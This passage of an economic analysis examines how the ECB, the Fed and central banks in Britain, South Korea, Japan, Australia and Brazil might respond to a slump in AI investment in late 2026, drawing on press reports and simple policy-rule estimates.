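The ECB raised its deposit rate, the one it uses to steer inflation, to 2.5% in September. Its president, Christine Lagarde, called the decision a "no brainer" and said it was unanimous, according to Continuum Economics' *ECB Hikes by 25bp to 2.5%, leaves the door open*. The bank also raised its forecasts for growth and inflation. Markets then expected further increases in December and March, but Continuum Economics thought the ECB was in no hurry to make them.

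On 29 October the ECB held its deposit rate at 2.5%, with inflation at nearly double its 2% target (Euronews, *ECB holds rates at 2.5%*, 2026), so the real rate was about −1.5%. The bank wanted "additional information" before changing the rate again (Koroes, *ECB holds rates as it waits for ‘additional information’*, 2026). It said rising energy prices threatened to push up inflation and weaken growth (EconoTimes, *ECB holds deposit rate at 2.5% as Lagarde announces early departure*, 2026). Lagarde also announced that she would leave on 7 February, so her successor would decide on any March increase.

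The Fed and the ECB both waited for more information. Fed officials wanted to know whether a strong source of demand would last, while the ECB faced an energy shock that was already weakening a slow-growing economy. The euro area has much less AI investment than the United States, so a slump in that investment would affect it mainly through exports, share prices and the exchange rate.

The weaker dollar in the IMF's slowdown scenario would make oil cheaper in euros. Cheaper imports and weaker demand would both lower euro-area inflation, so the ECB could probably respond to a given loss of output with less hesitation than the Fed.

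Energy also contributed a lot to Britain's inflation. Consumer prices rose by 3.6% in the year to October, the highest rate in a year, and fuel prices rose by 7.5%, according to Investment Week's *US outlook stable but uncertainty remains over AI investment and geopolitics*. If fuel makes up about 3% of household spending, that increase adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to inflation. A weaker dollar would help the Bank of England in the same way it would help the ECB.

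### Asian exporters, Australia and Brazil

The Bank of Korea is exposed to AI through foreign orders for South Korean chips. The 2026 chip boom gave it more reason to worry about excess demand and less about growth. An AI slump would reverse this within months. If, for example, the slump cut South Korean output by 3% and a weaker won kept inflation unchanged, the Taylor rule would imply a policy rate 1.5 percentage points lower.

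In practice the Bank of Korea might do much less. South Korea's chip exports fell by almost a quarter in 2023, when inflation averaged 3.6% against a target of 2%. The bank still kept its policy rate at 3.5% from January 2023 until October 2024, as it was also worried about household debt and a weak won. That episode is a better guide to an AI slump in 2027 than the dot-com crash, because the bank faced both falling chip exports and above-target inflation.

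Japan sells chipmaking equipment and materials and imports nearly all its oil. Georgieva had endorsed the Bank of Japan's rate increases in October 2026. After an earlier increase, to 0.25% on 31 July 2024, the Nikkei share index fell by 12.4% on 5 August, partly because of fears of a US recession. Two days later the bank's deputy governor, Shinichi Uchida, said it would not raise rates while markets were unstable. Shares recovered, and the bank raised its rate again in January 2025, so the fall delayed the next increase by a few months at most.

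Australia's central bank roughly followed the middle course that Georgieva's advice allows. Spivak reports that in early November it raised its policy rate to the highest level in 18 years, but forecast slower growth and stopped signalling that it was ready to raise rates again. Investors call this a "dovish" increase because the rate rises while expectations for later rates fall. Spivak does not link the decision to AI, so it illustrates the middle course but not a response to an AI slowdown.

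Brazil's central bank held its policy rate at 13.75% in early November. Brazil exports oil and food and makes few of the chips that AI data centres need, so a fall in AI orders would do it little direct damage. The larger danger, as for Indonesia, is that frightened investors would withdraw their money and weaken the currency. At that rate, the central bank has far more room to cut than the ECB, but a quick cut could drive away more investors.

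### The weeks before the December meeting

Neither the Fed nor the ECB changed course because of an AI slowdown, and the spending data did not show one. Much of the evidence Fed officials had been waiting for in October, such as Nvidia's results and the revised third-quarter growth figure, pointed to stronger demand. Financing conditions were less clear. Shares had fallen sharply, but the big technology companies had not yet announced smaller budgets in response.

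Press reports do not show any central banker answering Georgieva directly. In an interview twelve days after her remarks, Waller argued for "more aggressive actions" against inflation. Most other Fed officials who spoke publicly that week also wanted higher rates. The Fed's first meeting since her remarks was due on 8 and 9 December, and traders considered a quarter-point increase almost certain.
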